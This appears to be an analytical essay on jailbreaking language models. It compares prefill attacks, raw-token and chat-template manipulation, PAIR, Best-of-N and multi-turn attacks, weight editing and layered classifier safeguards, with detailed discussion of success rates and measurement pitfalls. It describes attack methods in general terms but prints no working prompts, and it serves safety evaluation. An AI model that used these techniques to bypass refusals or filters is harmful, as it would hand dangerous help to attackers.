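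The leak persists in software for serving open models. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, tested vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp with a small Qwen3 model, using only logit bias and the tokens the model chose. Earlier methods recover the gaps between logits but not their absolute values, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong used rounding errors to recover the absolute values too, on all 128 test inputs in each program. The absolute values should not help with a jailbreak, since the gaps already determine every probability.

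### What hosted APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI's API reference still lists both log-probabilities and logit bias, but users' reports suggest that OpenAI has withdrawn them unevenly across its models. One user wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that no reasoning model since o1-preview had offered log-probabilities. Another user, in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities. If that is right, an attacker can use logit bias to rebuild the missing log-probabilities.

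Some access had returned by around March 2026, when a user in the discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got up to five log-probabilities per position from GPT-5.1. For the same user, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, so the restriction looks more like a fault than a security policy.

The attack that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro needs log-probabilities, which Google's Gemini 3.X models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not return, although some of OpenAI's other current models still can. Anthropic's API did not offer log-probabilities for any of the Claude models that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2025. OpenAI is also retiring older models with fuller access. It scheduled GPT-4 Turbo to shut down in October 2026 and GPT-4.1 mini in January 2027.

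## What changes when attackers control raw tokens?

The attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed both log-probabilities and permission to write part of the model's answer. On most open-weight models, an attacker who writes the opening of the answer can usually get the rest without log-probabilities, even if the model refuses nearly every direct request.

### What a local user can write

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change the chat template or leave it out. Developers mostly teach refusal on conversations that use the template. Without it, a harmful request looks less like the examples the model learned to refuse, and the model may treat the request as a document to continue. But wrong control tokens also make models worse at ordinary tasks, so the attacker gets a less capable model.

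A local user can also insert role markers anywhere. They can end the user's turn early, invent a system message, or mark the model's reasoning as finished before it has begun. A hosted service can prevent this by treating any markers in user input as ordinary text.

The third power is prefill, which means writing the start of the model's answer. The assistant turn is still open, so the model has to continue from the attacker's words. OpenAI's chat API lets developers invent an earlier assistant turn instead, but the template then closes that turn and opens a new one, so the model begins a fresh answer and can still refuse.

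None of this requires the gradient-guided searches that researchers use to find strange token strings, and a chat user could usually paste those strings in anyway. Most of the evidence on raw token access concerns prefill.

### Why prefill weakens refusal

Because each token of an answer depends on the request x and on everything written so far, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y(1) | x) × p(y(2) | x, y(1)) × p(y(3) | x, y(1), y(2)) × …

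Suppose every answer opens by either agreeing or refusing, and that an answer which opens with a refusal almost never turns harmful. Then, approximately,

P(harmful | x) = P(agrees | x) × P(harmful | x, agrees).

Suppose a model agrees to a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts and, after agreeing, gives harmful help 90% of the time. Someone who sends the request through a chat window gets a harmful answer about 0.09% of the time. An attacker who writes the agreement for the model gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

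Developers can lower P(harmful | x) by reducing either factor, and testers who only send requests can't tell which one fell. Only a reduction in the second factor protects against prefill. If training had reduced that factor to 10%, the same attack would succeed 10% of the time.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains the weakness in much the same way. Safety training often makes refusal tokens very likely right after a harmful request, and an agreeable opening makes them less likely. Researchers call safety training "shallow" when its effect is concentrated in the first few tokens.

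### The 50-model study

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The study compared 23 strategies for writing a prefill, none of them tailored to a particular model. For 20 of the strategies, an open model with its refusals removed wrote the prefills. Each strategy had five variants per request, for a total of 115 attempts at each request.

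Two judge models scored the answers without seeing the prefill. One gave a score from 0 to 5 for how much an answer would help someone do harm, and the other gave a yes or no. An answer counted as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 4 and the second said yes. Let S(r, a) be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy a succeeded on request r, and 0 otherwise. For n requests, the study reports two rates:

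best-strategy rate = max over a of [(1/n) × Σ S(r, a)]

any-strategy rate = (1/n) × Σ [max over a of S(r, a)]

The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who knows which strategy works best on the model and tries its five variants. The any-strategy rate describes an attacker who tries all 115 prefills on every request, so it can never be lower than the best-strategy rate.

The baseline is unusually careful. The team sent each request 115 times without a prefill and, for the best-strategy comparison, split those answers into 23 groups of five and took the best group. More attempts therefore can't explain the gap between the baseline and the attack. The baseline also partly guards against judging errors, since if the two judges had often mistaken refusals for help, the baseline rates would have been high too. It is a weaker guard against the judges counting answers as successful when they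 are on topic but not useful, and prefill probably produces more of those answers.

The main comparison covers six large, recent models. Most resisted direct requests fairly well, although DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests when each was repeated 115 times. With prefill, the best-strategy rate was 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct. The any-strategy rate approached 100% on all five. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant, with a best-strategy rate of about 32% and an any-strategy rate of 75%.

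### Simple and elaborate openings

Refusal in larger models seems to depend on more than the first few tokens, because some agreeable openings work much better than others. Results on two smaller models are consistent with refusal depending on those tokens alone. Kien Do, a software developer who writes for the security company Trend Micro, cites Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's finding that a compliant-sounding opening succeeded up to 95% of the time on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and 77% on Llama-3.1-8B. Across the six larger models, a generic promise to help succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.1% for a promise that named the topic of the request. The three best strategies, which averaged between 67% and 74%, were imitating system messages, citing invented research, and presenting the answer as already under way.

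The studies used different requests and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the 19.6% suggests that recent models can often recover after an agreeable opening, and that their refusal training affects more than the first few tokens. But that training doesn't withstand a longer opening specific to the request.

Strategies that garbled the text, for instance by reversing it or breaking it up with punctuation, mostly failed.

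### Model size

Struppek and colleagues found similar any-strategy rates for small and large models in most of the families they compared. They conclude that size alone does not improve robustness. Because nearly all the rates were close to 100%, the comparison shows that large models are vulnerable to prefill, but not whether they take more attempts to break than small ones. Only the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models showed a clear trend, with larger models more vulnerable. The team suggests that a difference in architecture may be the reason, but one family is too little evidence to tell.

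### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes its reasoning between two control tokens and then gives its final answer. An attacker with raw token access can prefill the start of the reasoning, or skip the reasoning and prefill the final answer.

When the team prefilled the reasoning of Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7, and the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, successful attacks typically produced the harmful material inside the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The team counted these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained organised, step-by-step instructions. This is the right choice for open-weight models, whose users can read every token. A judge who saw only the final answers, or a tester using a service that hides the reasoning, would have scored the same models as much safer.

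When the prefill was placed in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, all 23 strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests, because the model usually noted that the request was disallowed and then refused. When the reasoning was left empty and the prefill was placed in the final answer, they succeeded on at least 99%. The model's resistance seems to come largely from its reasoning, which anyone who runs it locally can switch off. This is harder with recent Qwen models, which mostly reasoned even after a marker for the end of reasoning.

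Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. It normally solves 96.2% of the problems on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and almost every strategy lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. This matters less for requests that mainly call for factual knowledge, as most of those in ClearHarm do. The team also wrote a prefill that resembled GPT-OSS's own reasoning, which avoided most of this loss. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. The harmful answers were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754.

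A prefill made for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate on that model from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8%. The team says it did little prompt engineering for the GPT-OSS prefill. So the 25% and 32.4% are better read as results of generic attacks than as estimates of how well these models resist a tailored prefill.

### Prefill compared with editing the weights

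Anyone who can prefill an open-weight model locally can also edit its weights. Struppek and colleagues compared prefill on three models with abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove refusals.

| Model | Best prefill strategy, 5 attempts | All prefill strategies, 115 attempts | Edited weights, no prefill, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 92.2% | at least 99% | 98.3% |
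| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | close to 100% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 75% | 78.2% |

The team describes the edited models as roughly matching the prefill results when an attacker can try every strategy, but that comparison allows 115 attempts with prefill and five with the edited models. With five attempts each, the two methods perform similarly on the first two models, but editing the weights is far more effective on Qwen3-Next Thinking, at least compared with prefills not tailored to that model.

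Answer quality also varied. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth, it chose the prefilled GPT-OSS-120B's answer over the edited version's in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen models, it chose the edited version's answer in 85.8% of cases for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. The team picked the best answer to each request before comparing, and prefill had produced more answers to pick from, so the GPT-OSS result may somewhat overstate prefill's advantage.

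The team did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, but expects that most were, since the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The requests were also fairly general, so the results may not carry over to technically difficult ones.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The sharpest contrast on a single model comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer and much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it ahead of GPT-6 Astra on one test of coding agents. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 9 November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers wrote the opening of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

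They used the same short text for every request. Most prefills in the 50-model study were written for a specific request, and the generic promise to help did badly. A fixed text that works almost every time is more worrying, because one person can write it and anyone can reuse it without skill or computing power. Moonshot also had some warning, since its earlier Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models on which the best strategy exceeded 90%.

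The testers could have used either Moonshot's API or the downloaded weights. Moonshot put the model on its API in October and promised the weights by 4 November, five days before the test appeared. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face now offers them for download. Which one the testers used affects what the result implies about Moonshot's hosted service, where the company could block prefill or add a filter. It makes little difference to the risk from the published weights, because whoever runs them controls how every answer begins.

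The 0.3% depends on the requests and the setting. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as tool-using agents in an isolated environment. Its 735 requests came from real conversations and covered fraud and invasions of privacy as well as hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro went along with dangerous requests in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate of the 15, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The effect of the prefill would be very large even against a baseline of 8.4%.

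Arena's results also show that an answer's opening is correlated with compliance when the model writes that opening itself. Across the 15 models, runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for runs that began with text. This is only a correlation, since a model that is going to comply is presumably more likely to start with a tool call. Prefill experiments are better evidence that the opening itself matters, because the testers choose the opening.

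The 99-point gap on Kimi K3.1 Pro still overstates what raw token access adds, because it compares an attack with a plain request. A chat user could also attack the model with a cleverly written prompt.

### Prefill through hosted APIs

FAR.AI's test of another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, does include such prompts. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's official API, so its customers could use prefill in May 2026 without downloading the model.

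| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What the attacker writes | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | User message | 0% | – |
| Public jailbreak | User message | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | User and system messages | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Prefill | User and system messages, start of the answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

Prefill was the slowest of the three attacks and needed the most access, yet it did no better than the others. The 15 minutes understate the effort behind the public jailbreak, because somebody else had already written it for an older DeepSeek model and shared it on social media. Even so, an attacker would have lost almost nothing if DeepSeek had blocked prefill. We can learn little about the raw token interface from the large gap between prefill and the 0% for direct requests on this model, because an ordinary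 user message worked just as well.

Other companies block prefill. An OpenAI engineer, quoted by Do, told a developer on the company's forum that "we have no plans to allow pre-fill", and Anthropic has been withdrawing the feature from its newer Claude models. A company that keeps prefill can screen both the text its customers write and the finished answer.

Blocking prefill helps most when a model resists chat attacks well but complies once an attacker has written the start of its response, and when only the developer can run the model. The second condition fails for open-weight models. DeepSeek and Moonshot can remove prefill from their own APIs, but other companies can host the same weights and allow it, and anyone with enough hardware can run the weights themselves.

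## What does a test through a chat API measure?

If a provider rejects prefill, outside attackers can only send ordinary messages. When the model runs on a private computer, only its trained refusals protect against a harmful answer. The developer's servers add filters, rate limits, monitoring and the threat of a ban. Testers report an attack success rate in both cases, but the rate on the developer's servers measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

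### The model and the system around it

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection against people who want to use GPT-6 Astra for hacking. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on the traffic, and looks for abuse afterwards. It also makes the model refuse more often for accounts it considers risky, so a tester with a clean account may face a more permissive system than a known attacker would.

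Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a two-stage filter for hacking requests. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a tester also has to check which model wrote the answer.

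Leaving aside rate limits and bans, the chance that one attempt succeeds against such a system is

P(success) = P(model would comply) × P(no filter blocks | model would comply).

Suppose 1% of jailbreak attempts through a chat API succeed. The model might have no filters and comply 1% of the time, or it might comply every time behind filters that catch 99% of attempts. A tester would measure the same success rate in both cases, but in the second, removing the filters would raise it to 100%.

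Developers publish scores both for models alone and for models with their safeguards. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were run on the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer of defense. Most of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards were run on the model and filters together. Comparing the two companies' figures would therefore mean comparing a model alone with a model plus its filters.

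Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, without some of Fable 5's filters. On plain harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.1% of the time and Fable 5 96.9%. Fable 5's extra filters made no visible difference because they cover only a few subjects. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser engine, Mythos 5 gained full control of the target program in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. ExploitBench measures ability, and nobody tried to evade the filters, so these figures show what the filters cover but not how hard they are to evade.

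### Three kinds of chat attack

Chat attackers see no gradients or log-probabilities, so they have to learn from the text of the replies or rely on luck.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model acts as the attacker. It writes a prompt, reads the target's reply, and uses the reply to rewrite the prompt. Refusals often include a reason, which helps guide the rewrite, and a judge model can add a score. Wu and colleagues report that PAIR finds jailbreaks in fewer than 20 queries. A related method, TAP, explores several rewrites as branches of a tree and drops the unpromising ones. TAP reached up to 94% success on GPT-4o with 30 queries. Both methods depend on how good the attacker model is. The text-only search that has the target compare two prompts belongs to the same broad family.

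Best-of-N needs much less feedback. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request and sent new versions until one worked. The attacker only needs to know whether each answer is harmful, and doesn't use the result of one attempt to guide the next. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate was 41% with 100 altered versions and 78% with 10,000.

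For many models, the success rate after N attempts roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Claude figures imply a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts would roughly halve −log(ASR). By that rule, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests. Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by predicting the result of 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, and were wrong by 4.4 percentage points on average. They had no data beyond 10,000.

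With 500 attempts on three leading models, randomly altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones, so repetition alone does not explain the attack's success. But when the team resent a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time, so best-of-N mostly finds lucky attempts rather than reusable jailbreaks. The team also turned off an optional safety filter in Google's Gemini API, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Even a test on a hosted model can therefore leave out part of the system.

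Multi-turn attacks spread a request over a conversation. The attacker might begin with harmless questions and escalate, or ask for the parts of a harmful answer separately. Each reply helps the attacker choose the next message and becomes part of the model's input for later turns. This is a little like prefill, except that the attacker has to get the model to write the text.

These attacks should be vulnerable to different safeguards. A provider could probably spot thousands of nearly identical requests from one account, but 20 varied ones would be much harder to notice. To catch a multi-turn attack, a filter has to check the whole conversation, because each message may look harmless on its own.

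### Single messages and conversations

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models. They work at Cisco, which sells this kind of testing. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from a private database. GPT-3.5 Turbo played the attacker in the conversations. It pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies, usually over five to ten turns, and judged whether it had succeeded.

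| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average rose from 13.1% to 64.2%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

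A tester who used only single messages would clearly have underestimated what a chat user can do to most of these models, but it is harder to say how much of the increase comes from the conversation itself. The two tests used different requests, and the attacker in a conversation could adapt and try again after a refusal, while each single prompt was fixed and got one attempt. An attacker can also adapt and retry without continuing the same conversation, as PAIR does when it starts a fresh one for each attempt. Separating the effect of conversation from the effect of persistence would require a comparison that gives both attackers the same goals and the same number of replies.

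The choice of strategy made less difference than the choice of model. The best and worst of the five strategies were at most 16 points apart on any one model.

The conversation sample may also be small. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 62 per model if that is the total. The margin of error would then be up to 12 points either way, enough to explain Gemma's gap of 10.5 points but none of the others. Chang and colleagues think Gemma's gap may be smaller because of Google's emphasis on safety, but this version of Gemma has only one billion parameters and may have been too weak to complete some of the tasks.

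The paper reports running the models through API endpoints or on local machines but doesn't specify which model ran where. If any endpoint had filters, some of the scores measure the effect of those filters as well as the models' own refusals.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Even through the narrowest interface, an ordinary user message, an attack can work as well as prefill, as it did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so their results cover the model together with any filters DeepSeek had placed around it.

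The public jailbreak dated from DeepSeek-V3.2 and still worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek could have trained the model to resist it or filtered it out at the API. If the company tried either, it didn't work. The jailbreak also left nearly all of the model's ability in biology, chemistry and coding intact.

Wider access could hardly raise an attack success rate that is already close to 100%, so the chat result alone is enough to show that this model's refusals fail, whoever runs the model.

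### What layered safeguards add

Success rates are less useful for the best-defended hosted systems, so testers often report how much time or money a jailbreak takes. Xander Davies leads a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that tries to break AI safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. A known public attack broke the earlier model in about ten minutes, while the later one took more than seven hours to break. The institute had still broken every model it had tried.

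Protection varied by subject. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The average result of a test that mixes the two will depend heavily on the share of requests that involve biological misuse. Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers. In a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

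FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four hosted models to measure the cost of jailbreaking them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built software that combined known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It estimates that an attacker with its software could find one that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5 for $58, and could break Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found no such jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where it estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

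All four models were hosted, so hosting alone doesn't explain the difference. The estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, so an expert might well pay less.

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests. OpenAI chose prompts that had been effective against earlier models, and FAR.AI used different ones, so their results for the model aren't directly comparable. Still, the two results suggest that much of the hosted system's resistance to jailbreaks comes from its filters.

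Anthropic has published the most detail about attackers' effort. Some of its testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked Opus 4.8 protected by very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single hacking questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Several steps of some attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
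| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working exploit for Firefox |

These results are strong evidence that the safeguards make attacks take more effort, but the hours are an imperfect measure of that effort. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned that its times do not measure relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Bounty participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block.

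Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind the conversation and take up to 400 turns. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards. This is weaker evidence than the outside tests because Anthropic designed both the tasks and the attacker, but it avoids the outside tests' main limitation.

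Testers have jailbroken other well-defended systems faster. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the AI Security Institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. In February 2026, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to find universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying this method against the Fable-style safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions.

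A provider can also repair a hosted system after a successful attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a bypass that Amazon researchers found in June, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Within about three weeks of the model's launch, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. A chat score for a hosted system can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

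### If the weights leave the server

Anyone who obtains a hosted model's weights can run it without classifiers, monitoring or bans, just like the user of an open-weight model. The model alone may therefore comply more often than the hosted system's low score in a chat test suggests, even when it receives only ordinary chat messages.

Opus 4.8 illustrates how much can depend on the filters. With its default safeguards, it completed 57% of the tasks for Anthropic's automated attacker. When it had safeguards like Fable 5's, the public bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the attackers and methods differed, but Anthropic had changed the safeguards and not the model's weights, which a thief would get without either set of filters.

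The filters can also remain effective while the underlying model becomes slightly worse at handling harmful requests. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards.

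Davies saw much less progress in safeguards when attackers could manipulate the weights directly, and according to the summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The summary doesn't explain how the institute calculated that figure, which compares different models, so we can't use it to estimate how much easier a particular hosted model would become to attack if its weights leaked. That would require attacking the same weights with and without the safeguards, using the same requests and effort.

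## How much of the gap comes from the interface itself?

Published success rates usually differ in several ways besides the interface, and these can matter just as much. Three teams ran Andriushchenko and colleagues' log-probability search on the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 2%. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports 48%. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *JailbreakRadar*, reports 88%. All three used the same model, type of attack and interface, so the 86-point spread must come from the requests, the judges and each team's attack setup.

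### What changes along with the interface

Attacks on embeddings or gradients need the model's weights, so researchers mostly test them on small open models, while many chat tests target large hosted systems with filters. Comparing the two can therefore overstate how much wider access helps an attacker. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to find tokens to add to the request. GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, which has seven billion parameters. Over the same range, the success rate of ready-made jailbreak templates, which need only chat access, fell from 99% to 94%.

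Some test sets include questions that a model has little reason to refuse. Chu and colleagues tested eight models with no attack, and on average the models gave answers that counted as successful jailbreaks to 41% of the questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that one of the questions is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Easy requests raise the scores of weak attacks most, so they tend to hide differences between interfaces.

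**Judge.** If a share s of answers is truly harmful, a judge will on average report

measured rate = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Attacks that add nonsense text may produce more of the strange answers that judges mistake for successes. This would favour gradient attacks and probably embedding attacks. The risk is greatest with keyword rules. When Park and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 100 answers, a keyword rule wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

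An attack has an advantage if it gets more attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG scored 31% with one answer per request, while an attack that only changes the decoding settings scored 89% with 392 answers per request.

Some of the measured gap may come from differences in compute and effort. Gradient attacks need a lot of compute, so testers may stop them early and underestimate how much wide access helps an attacker. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own attack than the ones they compare it with. Sabbaghi and colleagues raised PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 20% to 66% just by giving it a stronger attacker model. Better attack design also produced the entire rise to 100% against circuit breakers, and a poor search explains why access to log-probabilities seemed to make attacks on GPT-4.1 mini less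 successful.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each prefill independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 69% with 115 prefills, the number used per request in the 50-model study, and 98% with 392. A tester could therefore report 1%, 69% or 98% for the same attack through the same interface.

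Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes the success rate grow more slowly than the formula predicts from the average p. In the extreme case, one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. The average is still 1%, but the success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, which gives

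ASR(k) = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function and α and β set the shape of the distribution. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average p is again 1%, but 115 attempts break only about 23% of requests.

Even a Beta distribution can fail to fit the data. In the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a single Beta distribution could not fit the results because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100. Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. According to the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, as attempts increase, the chance that every attempt fails falls as a power law when the attack prompt is weak and exponentially when it is strong. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law and suggests that the exponential part may be an artefact of small datasets. It therefore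 seems unsafe to test one interface with 10 attempts and another with 1,000, and then correct for the difference with a formula.

Attempts on the same request may not be independent. If the model always picks its most likely token, sending the same prompt again gets the same answer. An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than one who makes independent attempts, but may also get stuck. When Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from 3 rounds to 15 on Llama 2, it succeeded on only two more requests. After several refusals, PAIR tended to drift away from the original request.

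A baseline should therefore have as many attempts as the attack, as in the prefill study by Struppek and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the questions from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without an attack and at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions, close to the 88% for the best of the 17 attacks in the original study. The two studies used different judges and many of the questions were mild, so this doesn't show that the attack was useless. But the original baseline of 31%, from single attempts, made the attack look much more effective than it was.

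### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the judge and the arrangement of attempts can change a result. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and compared three judges:

- a keyword rule, which counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success;
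- a classifier trained on human preferences between answers;
- Qwen3-30B, a language model that graded answers using StrongREJECT's instructions.

One attack translated each request into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The team read one Vicuna answer for each request and found that 31 of the 50 were just the request translated back into English, so the keyword rule was clearly wrong to count them as successes.

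The choice of judge also affects which level of access looks more effective. Averaged over the three models, PAIR, which needs only chat access, beats the gradient-based GCG by 91.3% to 66.0% under the keyword rule. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, GCG leads by 26.7% to 20.7%. Because that lead is small and PAIR had more answers per request, neither result is strong evidence about the value of gradients.

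In a second experiment, the team changed the number and arrangement of attempts on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (hides the request in a nested story) | 32%, one answer | 66%, five answers |
| Rewriting (rephrases the request repeatedly) | 64%, five searches of up to five rounds | 16%, one search of up to five rounds |

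Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. In the revised test, rewriting had fewer starting points as well as fewer answers, so the number of answers alone may not explain the reversal.

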